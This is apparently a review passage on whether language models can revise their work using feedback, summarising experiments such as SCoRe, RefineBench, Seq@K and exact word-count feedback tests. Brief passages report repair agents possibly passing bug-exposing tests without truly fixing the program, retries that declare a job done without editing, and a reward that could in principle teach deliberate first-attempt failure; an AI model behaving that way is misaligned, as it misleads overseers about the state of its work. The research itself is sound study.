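An AI agent that fails to fix a bug has more information than a model rereading its own answer, because it has run the code and seen the result. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested how much this helps. They had GPT-5.4 mini make six attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python projects, which produced 181 failures. The agent then retried each failure from the original code in five ways.

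| What the agent received | Bugs fixed on retry |
|---|---|
| Only the original prompt | 29.8% |
| A shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% |
| A lesson that the model wrote from that transcript | 37.2% |
| A digest of the failing tests and error messages | 35.4% |
| The lesson and the digest | 39.8% |

Every kind of memory did better than the plain retry, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data are consistent with anything from slight harm to a gain of about 19 points, so they don't show that memory is useless.

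The comparison between the lesson and the transcript is the most relevant to self-critique. The model wrote the lesson from the same shortened transcript, so the lesson was a critique that added no new information. It listed suspected files, a root cause and next steps, and it did 1.7 points worse than the transcript (95% interval from 8.7 worse to 4.9 better). This is roughly what one would expect from Tao and colleagues' argument.

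The lessons weren't bad, either. In 92.8% of cases they named a file that the real fix changed. But when the first file listed was right, the retry succeeded 37.6% of the time, hardly more than the 34.8% when it was not. (Only 23 lessons were in the second group, and naming the right file is still a long way from explaining the bug.)

Ye and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent only that it failed. In a later set of runs, GPT-5.4 mini fixed 28% of the bugs with a plain retry, 31% with only a notice of failure and 43% with the transcript. The larger GPT-5.4 fixed 48%, 41% and 58%. Neither model gained significantly from the notice. The smaller model did significantly better with the transcript than with the notice, the only clear result among twelve such comparisons. A record of what happened may therefore help more than a notice of failure alone.

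Part of the transcript's benefit may come from more retries making an edit, rather than from better diagnosis. In the main experiment, 30.9% of plain retries ended without changing any Python file, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. The agent had at most eight responses per attempt, and in some plain retries it declared the job done without making an edit. Retries that edited one of the right files succeeded about as often with the transcript (46.4%) as without it (44.3%).

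Some of the extra fixes were also flawed in ways the main score didn't measure, because it counted only the tests that had exposed the bug. When Ye and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript failed other tests that the real fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 plain retries. Counting only the fixes that also passed those tests reduced the transcript's advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0. The agent may have used the old test results to pass the tests that had exposed the bug without fully repairing the program.

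## The view that acting on feedback is a skill that training can supply

Language models are usually trained to produce good first answers. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for good answers it writes itself. Neither method normally includes a second draft, so a model may have seen plenty of criticism and good work without ever practising how to use criticism to improve a draft. If this is why errors survive revision, training on revision should help more than further training on first answers.

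Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They used two models that are now old, Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming. Before presenting their own method, SCoRe, they worked out why simpler ways of teaching revision fail.

### Why imitating good corrections falls short

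The simplest approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions, both using answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, called STaR, the model answered many problems and revised its answers, and they trained it on the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. In the second, called Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presented the second as a revision of the first. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers unchanged.

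The table shows the results on 500 competition problems, with SCoRe for comparison. The repair and damage rates follow from the published shares of answers that changed.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
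| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After STaR training, the model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example it had learned from ended in a changed answer. Adding right-to-right examples, in which both attempts are correct, fixed this but also halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, adding them stopped the model from correcting any. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to make its first attempt as good as possible and then repeat it with few or no edits.

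A second problem is that the examples contain errors the model made before training, and training changes the errors it makes. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. In programming, Pair-SFT likewise raised the share of faulty PaLM 2 programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

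*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure. Models learned to reliably correct errors that researchers inserted into a model's written reasoning, but even on toy tasks they did not learn to correct their own. The inserted errors covered the same range as real ones, but a model's own errors may be more plausible to it.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

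Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated errors because the model always practises on its current ones, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for correct second attempts, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not widen. A model can produce a correct second attempt by fixing a wrong answer or by answering correctly the first time and repeating it, and both strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems.

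SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for

*r*₂ − β*D*,

where *r*₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Because the first attempts have to stay much as they were, the model can earn more only by revising better.

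The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts and α is a positive constant. With α = 2, and ignoring a small penalty for drift, the totals are as follows.

| First attempt, then second | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
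| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |

Without the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one gets the same reward as correcting a wrong answer, but the bonus makes it the lowest-rewarded outcome. The bonus also rewards a wrong answer followed by a right one more than two right answers, which could in principle teach a model to fail first on purpose. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first attempts were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus. Leaving out either the bonus or the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to a little over 2.

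The untrained model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On mathematics, then, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, and the trained model still failed to correct 85.5% of its wrong answers.

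Programming tasks gave better evidence that repair is a skill models can learn. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one collection of short Python tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It fixed about 32% of its wrong first answers, compared with 17% before training.

Correcting answers with SCoRe also improved accuracy more than using the same budget for fresh attempts. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points. A stricter comparison is with a model trained by the usual reinforcement learning on first answers only. That model scored 61.8% on its first attempt and 59.4% after revising. SCoRe scored 64.4% after two attempts, only 2.6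 points more than that model's first attempt.

The most important limitation here is that nobody criticised the first attempt. The second prompt said only that "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked the model to correct any error. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, and got 24, which led to the right answer, 3. It fixed the error without naming it. SCoRe is good evidence that training can improve revision, but it doesn't establish that a model can learn to act on a list of faults. Kumar and colleagues also trained only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

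### What the reward leaves out

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also push it to the opposite extreme from collapse, where it rewrites everything. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found this in models trained to repair faulty programs. As training went on, more of the repaired programs worked, but the models changed far more lines than they needed to, in effect discarding the old program, including its good parts, and writing a new one.

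Ke and colleagues measured the size of a repair by its edit cost, which is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the faulty program. Changing two lines of a 20-line program gives an edit cost of 0.1. The reward is 0 for a program that fails its tests and up to 1 for a program that passes. The more a passing program's edit cost exceeds that of the model's other successful repairs, the larger the deduction from its reward. The deduction applies only once the model succeeds in repairing a given program often enough, so that it doesn't learn to make tiny edits that fix nothing.

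They then counted minimal fixes, meaning repairs that passed every test and changed no more than the reference solution did. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Training | Python, passes tests | Python, minimal fix | Verilog, passes tests | Verilog, minimal fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
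| None, but asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The two trained models pass almost the same number of tests, so pass rates alone would not reveal the difference between them. The difference matters a lot for self-refinement, because a model that rewrites a whole draft to fix one listed fault can introduce new ones. Asking a model for minimal changes helped much less than training it to make them.

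As with SCoRe, the model received no written critique. The bugs were also planted, both in training and in testing. For the training data, the model itself had inserted them into working programs. Given what happened with synthetic errors in reasoning, these gains may not extend to bugs that the model writes by accident.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to refine their reasoning before they finish an answer, instead of revising a completed draft. Their method, ProActive Self-Refinement, lets the model mark a passage as a refinement at any point in its reasoning and then continue from the corrected version. One part of the reward compares the refined answer with several answers the model gives to the same question without refining. Another language model scores all of these answers from 0 to 1. The refined answer receives a reward of 1 if its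 score exceeds the average of the others by a set margin, −1 if it falls short by that margin, and −0.5 if the difference is smaller, which discourages pointless changes.

Across ten tests, from mathematics to summarising news, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.2 points and reduced the number of tokens it wrote by 41.6%. It raised the older Qwen2.5-7B's average from 55.9% to 61.7%. Asking that model to refine as it went, with no training, lowered its average to 40.2%, and training it to imitate examples of such refinement raised the average only to 57.0%. These results fit the view that refinement is a skill a model learns by practice.

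The results varied a lot between tests, however. About four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from two of the ten tests, MMLU (from 46% to 75%) and summarising (from 31.6% to 49.9%). The starting score on MMLU is surprisingly low for this model, and training may have taught it to present its answers properly as much as to refine them. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, its score fell from 64.7% to 57.0%. A rival method that trains models to imitate examples of progressively better answers averaged 61.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, practically the same as Han and colleagues' method, but with Qwen3-8B it did worse than no training.

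### Training on written critiques

Other researchers put the critique itself into training. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this work, early studies used critiques to obtain better answers but then trained the model only on the task and the improved answer. Later studies kept the critique in the training examples, and their models learned how particular criticisms lead to particular changes. The survey also warns that a model trained this way may learn to follow every critique, including wrong ones. In self-refinement, where many of the listed faults can be imaginary, such a model could easily do more damage than one that ignores criticism.

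Putting critiques into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the usual reward for a sequence of attempts would still make sense if meaningless text replaced the feedback. A model could earn that reward by treating every critique as a request to try again. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second attempt, made after feedback, but hardly improved the first.

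Song and colleagues wanted models to retain what they learn from critiques, so they proposed two methods that use feedback from a separate judge only during training. In self-distillation, the model answers a question, reads the critique and revises its answer. The researchers then train it to produce the successful revision directly from the original question. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the judge's critique of its answer, so that it can critique its own work when no judge is available.

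In self-distillation, Song and colleagues measure each revision's reward against the average first attempt, because measuring it against the average revision can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose a model gets a question right in one of four first attempts, and critiques then lead to four right revisions. Measured against the average revision, each revision scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing because the feedback worked every time. Measured against the average first attempt, each scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model learns from all four.

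Both methods produced better first answers than standard reinforcement learning in reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. This supports the idea that a model can learn more from written criticism than from a score alone. But both methods aim to improve first drafts. They train a model to make fewer errors to begin with, which is a different skill from fixing an error that someone has just pointed out.

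*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that second skill. Its refinement prompt gives the model several attempts at the same task, each with a score and a critique, and asks for one response that combines their strengths and avoids the listed mistakes. The model thus practises the step that fails in self-refinement, though with scores that show which attempts were better.

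Training can also target the critic. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes work that leaves the reviser unchanged and trains a second model to write critiques that lead to better revisions. The agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic trained only once can go out of date, as the examples in Pair-SFT did. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses this by training the critic and agent together. Its critic receives the official score of each attempt and may offer only one or two suggestions, with no praise. A model reviewing its own draft alone does not have external feedback like that score.

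### Recovery from planted errors

Training may be strengthening an ability that models already have. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models, five of them without special training in reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B altered part of it, and the original model continued from the altered text as though the text were its own. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, and corrected the rate to $12.

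Silver and colleagues describe this ability as robust, but their figures are less encouraging. These are the shares of right answers on school mathematics.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
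| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The larger ordinary models recovered from the planted errors in fewer than half of cases and the small ones rarely did, although all of them could solve most of these problems when no error was planted. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are relatively easy to spot. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models corrected the planted error in 27% of their continuations.

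DeepSeek-R1's near-complete recovery fits the training view, but DeepSeek-R1 is also by far the largest model in the table. QwQ is a better comparison because it has less than half as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 72B and still recovered much more often from errors in its own openings. When given another model's opening, however, it did worse than Qwen 2.5 72B. Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning tied QwQ's habit of checking itself to its own style of writing, so an unfamiliar opening didn't trigger it. Self-Correction Bench, in which the word "Wait" prompted many corrections, also suggests that ordinary models can correct themselves but often don't.

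### How quickly these failures fade

If training can supply the missing skill, failures of self-correction should become rarer as developers train newer models. To measure how long published findings remain true, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings of many kinds on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each finding. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained in September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

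Among the failures that newer models no longer show, the closest to self-correction is abandoning correct answers when someone challenges them. GPT-3.5 did much the same when Huang and colleagues asked it to find problems with its answers. Losing this habit changes the damage rate, but newer models could keep their right answers without being any better at repairing wrong ones. Newer models also no longer have trouble with arithmetic in unusual number bases, so they might do much better on the base-16 multiplication that every model failed in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, whether or not they have become more responsive to feedback.

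Models acting as judges prefer their own work, and this is one of the three findings that grew stronger, so newer models are not in every respect better critics of their own drafts.

The retest is a good reason to distrust general claims based on old models, and even recent papers can rely on old models. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o. But Queen and Zou measured how effects changed over time, not what caused the changes. Larger models, longer reasoning or better data could each make a failure disappear without any training in revision.

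### Training that fails or does not carry over

The training view would be hard to defend if models had practised acting on accurate critiques but still didn't fix the faults named, on tasks otherwise within their ability. SCoRe's low repair rate on mathematics is not such a case, because no critique named the faults and many of the problems may have been too hard for the model. Some of the newest models come close to perfect when they receive exact feedback, so the gap can evidently close on some tasks, though it is unclear from their scores which part of their training closed it.

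Gains that vanish on new tasks would also count against the view, since a general revision skill should help with problems beyond those used in training. The evidence is mixed. SCoRe's improvement in programming carried over to a new set of problems, but both sets were short Python tasks. Han and colleagues trained on open-ended questions and found gains in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH rising from 68.4% to 73.6%.

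They also trained the same model with SCoRe, and its average over the ten tests fell from 55.9% to 48.2%, with lower scores on eight of them. With Qwen3-8B, SCoRe raised the average from 60.9% to 64.0%. Researchers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the drop does not refute Kumar and colleagues' results on Gemini. But the two results suggest that the same method of teaching revision can help one model and harm another of similar size from the same developer.

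## Does the failure remain when the feedback is complete and correct?

The rival views predict different results when a model receives complete and correct feedback from outside. If the model's own critiques are the weak step, this feedback should fix the failure. If the model is inflexible, or has never learned to act on criticism, faults should remain in the revision however good the feedback is. Success wouldn't distinguish between the view that models can't tell real errors from imagined ones and the view that a second look brings nothing new, because outside feedback both replaces a bad critique and supplies information the model didn't have.

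### Checklists that name what is missing

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including questions from the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities, and mathematics and statistics problems. Each problem has a checklist, with about ten yes-or-no items on average. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. (In a comparison with human experts, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict 90% of the time.)

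Each of 34 models wrote a first answer and could then revise it up to four times, for five turns in total. In self-refinement, the model was asked to keep improving its answer, or to stop if nothing seemed left to refine. In guided refinement, the prompt listed the checklist items the previous answer had failed, reworded as requirements. The table gives the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
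|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best final score but gained only 1.8 points, and no model gained more than 2.6. Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn, with most of their answers still incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning on its second turn than on its first.

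Guidance greatly improved the stronger models' results. Lee and colleagues write that proprietary models and large open ones became nearly perfect. That is a fair description of the 11 models that passed more than 90% of the problems, but not of Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4o (70.5%).

GPT-5's 79.0% pass rate probably has another cause. Its final answers satisfied 81.1% of the checklist items on average, so the 21% of answers that failed must have satisfied only about a tenth of their items. Llama 3.1 405B's failed answers satisfied about half of theirs. A model that read the feedback and missed a point or two would not score so close to zero, so GPT-5 may have returned empty or unfinished answers, perhaps because it reached the 10,000-token limit.

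The guided prompt shows a model both what the graders want and which of those things its answer lacks. In a further test, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without marking the failed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, up from 31.3% unaided, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, up from 4.6%. Both could evidently compare an answer with a list of criteria and fix much of what was missing, but without help they mostly lacked the list. When the prompt named only half of the checklist items, models handled those well but still struggled with the rest.

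Some checklist items also give away the answer. One biology question asks which three of eight groups of species are correct examples of mimicry or other defences, and one of its checklist items contains the solution, "1, 4, and 8". A model that fails this item only has to copy the numbers from the feedback. But an item for a probability question requires a specific counterexample without supplying one. The guided scores therefore include both copied answers and real repairs.

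### A critic who knows the criteria

RefineBench has no retry baseline for its guided condition, so some of the gains could come from extra attempts. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) supply one for newer models in *Seq@K*. They gave each of five models 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. They then counted how many of the first attempt's failed requirements the best later attempt satisfied.

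| What the model received before each new attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that knew the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the criteria helped no more than a plain retry, while those written with the criteria doubled the number of repairs. This is strong evidence that the critique is often the weak step. Claude Opus 4.7 could write useful critiques and act on them once it knew the criteria. In one condition, it critiqued its own answers with the criteria in view and went from solving none of the 30 tasks on the first attempt to solving half of them by the fifth.

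Still, about a quarter of the failed requirements were unmet after the informed critiques, and some models clearly did not follow the feedback. In one task, the model had to advise on side jobs and decline questions on other subjects. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered instead of declining. After feedback on this point, it kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed all five attempts for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal in its third attempt and passed in its fourth.

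To see how common this was, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It found that 44% of the revisions dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it, and 22% with none. Dealing with all of it was often not enough, because a revision could break a requirement that the previous draft had met. This happened mostly in tasks with many requirements. Even a complete list of faults doesn't identify which parts of the draft the model has to preserve.

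On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash returned the program unchanged in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

### Exact reports of broken rules

Both of these experiments use language models to mark most of the answers, and a model's verdict can be wrong. For *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues chose rules that a simple program can check without error. They used 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

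- exact length, where the text must have a given number of words and keep certain words or phrases
- word placement, where given words must appear, stand at given positions or end given sentences
- sentence rules, where the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a range of lengths.

After each draft, the program reported every rule that the text still broke. For a length task, the report included the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or delete. The same program counted a text as a success only if it met all the rules at once. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

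| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after up to eight revisions | Word placement | Sentence rules | Average after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
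| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The length tasks are the most informative because no model completed many of them at the first attempt, so GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score comes mostly from revision. It needed several rounds, meeting the rules in 32.4% of the length tasks after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four.

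Model size did not predict success well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56.0%. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers switched off thinking mode wherever they could in the models they ran on their own computers. Llama 3.1 has no such mode, so this could put Qwen3 at a disadvantage. The researchers also had these models always pick the most likely next token, but that probably matters less. In a smaller test with random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded in more than 80% of the length tasks and Qwen3 14B in about 13%.

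### The requested change and the actual change

Word counts make it possible to measure how a model responds to a correction. Let *N* be the target, and *W*(*y*ₜ) the number of words in draft *y*ₜ. The error is

*d*ₜ = *W*(*y*ₜ) − *N*,

so the requested change is −*d*ₜ. If the model's revision changes the length by *a*ₜ words, the new error is

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ + *a*ₜ.

Suppose a draft has 110 words and the target is 100. The error is +10, so the program prompts the model to delete ten words. These are some of the possible results.

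| Words in the revision | Actual change | New error | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 106 | −4 | +6 | Under-correction |
| 97 | −13 | −3 | Over-correction that still brings the text closer |
| 85 | −25 | −15 | Over-correction that leaves the text further away |
| 110 | 0 | +10 | No change in length, though the wording may differ |

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten models on the same 48 texts and asked each model to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time and left it unchanged 5.8% of the time. Qwen3 8B changed it in the right direction 47.4% of the time and left it unchanged 49.8% of the time. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request from deleting ten words to adding twenty.

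These habits seem to depend on training. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That version moved in the right direction only 30.7% of the time, a third as often as the finished model. For Qwen3 8B, instruction tuning reduced harmful edits from 47.3% to 14.2%, but it increased the share of edits that left the length unchanged, from 35.9% to 49.8%. These results fit the view that ordinary training may or may not develop the skill of acting on feedback. They also suggest that a model can learn to avoid harmful edits by changing very little.

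The quality of the first draft explains very little of the difference in how well models revise. To test this, the researchers gave two models the same draft and the same feedback on 240 length tasks. When both revised Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 17.1%. When both revised Qwen's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% and Qwen in 15.8%. In the same kind of comparison with Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, Llama was ahead by 42 to 77 percentage points. Llama also did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

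### Drafts that return word for word

When a model failed, it had usually written the same text more than once. Jiang, Liu and colleagues counted a repeat only if two drafts matched in every character. At least one repeat occurred in 84.8% of the failures on length tasks, 78.7% on word placement and 90.2% on sentence rules. In about half to two-thirds of all failures, the last three drafts were identical. Others ended in a cycle, such as alternating between two drafts. Most of these failures come from the weaker models, since the best ones hardly failed.

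Models that repeated themselves were also less likely to succeed in later rounds. For length tasks that a model had not solved after four revisions, the researchers estimated the odds of success in the next four, adjusting for differences between models and for how far the draft still was from its target. The odds for a model that had only repeated itself were about 0.047 times the odds for a model that had never repeated itself. If the second model had a 50% chance of success, the first would have about a 4.5% chance. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the repetition caused the failure.

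More rounds of revision seldom helped. When the researchers continued 144 failed attempts up to the 32nd revision, 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 filled the model's context window.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a possible reason for exact repeats. It tested six small models as agents that use software tools. Leaving a failed tool call and its error message in the transcript made all six models more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call in 19% of cases, though they would never have written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, whatever the error message was. The models could sometimes use the message, but the earlier text influenced them much more.

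### Deleting the earlier conversation

If old drafts make a model repeat itself, removing them should stop the repetition. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this right after a model had repeated itself on a length task. The model continued with either the whole conversation in its context or only the task, the current draft and the program's report on that draft.

Deleting the old conversation made the models much more likely to write something new in the next round, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. More of their edits also went in the right direction. But both models still failed in most cases. Llama's final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% (from 9 to 18 of 83 cases), a statistically borderline increase, and GLM's from 3.3% to 8.3% (from 4 to 10 of 120).

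Deletion did not always lead to more new drafts, either. With three other models on the other kinds of task, its effect ranged from 61 points fewer new drafts to 36 points more. The large drops occurred because, when a model's first revision is identical to its first draft, deleting the conversation recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. This happened in 209 cases, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same text again. Excluding these cases turned an apparent loss of 32 points for Qwen3 14B on sentence lengths into a gain of 13. Final success barely changed in most of these comparisons.

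Earlier attempts can also contain useful information. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, replacing them with a summary made almost no difference on programming tasks, but lowered success by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions and by 6 to 7 points on research and specialist-knowledge tasks. A user who starts a new conversation because the model is stuck may therefore lose details that the model needs.

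These results count against the simplest version of the inflexibility view, which is that the old answers hinder a model that could otherwise do the task. The old text did hinder many of the smaller models, but they couldn't reliably make the requested change even without it.

### How much the feedback leaves to work out

Complete and correct feedback doesn't always include the fix. A request to delete ten words nearly specifies the edit, as does a checklist item that states a missing fact. But a model correctly told that the fourth step of a proof doesn't follow still has to find a valid step. There may be none, in which case it may need to start over with a different approach. The same is true of an essay whose central argument is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.8% therefore doesn't show how often it could fix a failed proof.

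Word counts are also difficult because tokens often don't match whole words, so a model may revise toward a requested length and still miss it. Poor counting probably explains some of the under-correction and over-correction, but it is a less plausible explanation when a model returns the same text three times in a row.

Models score high in RefineBench when given feedback, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that models stop improving short of what good feedback should allow, a problem they call feedback friction. The feedback in the two experiments leaves the model different work to do, which helps explain the different results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both, so the difference is not simply due to newer models having overcome the problem. In RefineBench, its pass rate rose from 8.4% to 93.3% when the feedback named the checklist items it had missed. On competition mathematics,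 with feedback based on a full solution, it levelled off below its target.

The friction experiment masked the answers, so the solver had to complete the reasoning itself. RefineBench masked nothing, and its feedback often supplied the missing content. A model could easily be good at adding what a checklist asks for but bad at finding a new line of reasoning.

A model has the most to work out for itself when it is told only that its answer failed, as in the oracle test. Whether it can do so depends on the task. On two sets of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it could see its failed programs and was told they had failed than when it made independent attempts. Yen and colleagues think it could work out why the code had failed. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, the same kind of feedback raised scores by an average of one point across six models, presumably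 because the models could not learn what the graders wanted by rereading.

The result also depends on the strength of the model. The weakest models failed almost every time even with exact feedback about length, which left them nothing to diagnose, so their problem is clearly in the revision itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the failure almost disappears on these tasks, so when they fail to refine their own work on similar tasks, the problem is more likely in the critique.

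Neither experiment settles what the strongest models do when they receive correct feedback but still have hard reasoning left to do. A fair test would combine the two designs by using feedback confirmed by an exact checker, masking the answer, and choosing problems that need a new approach. The problems would also have to be much harder than those in the friction experiment, because current models already solve most competition questions of that level on the first attempt, leaving few errors to correct.

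## Does acting on a self-made list of errors do more harm than good?

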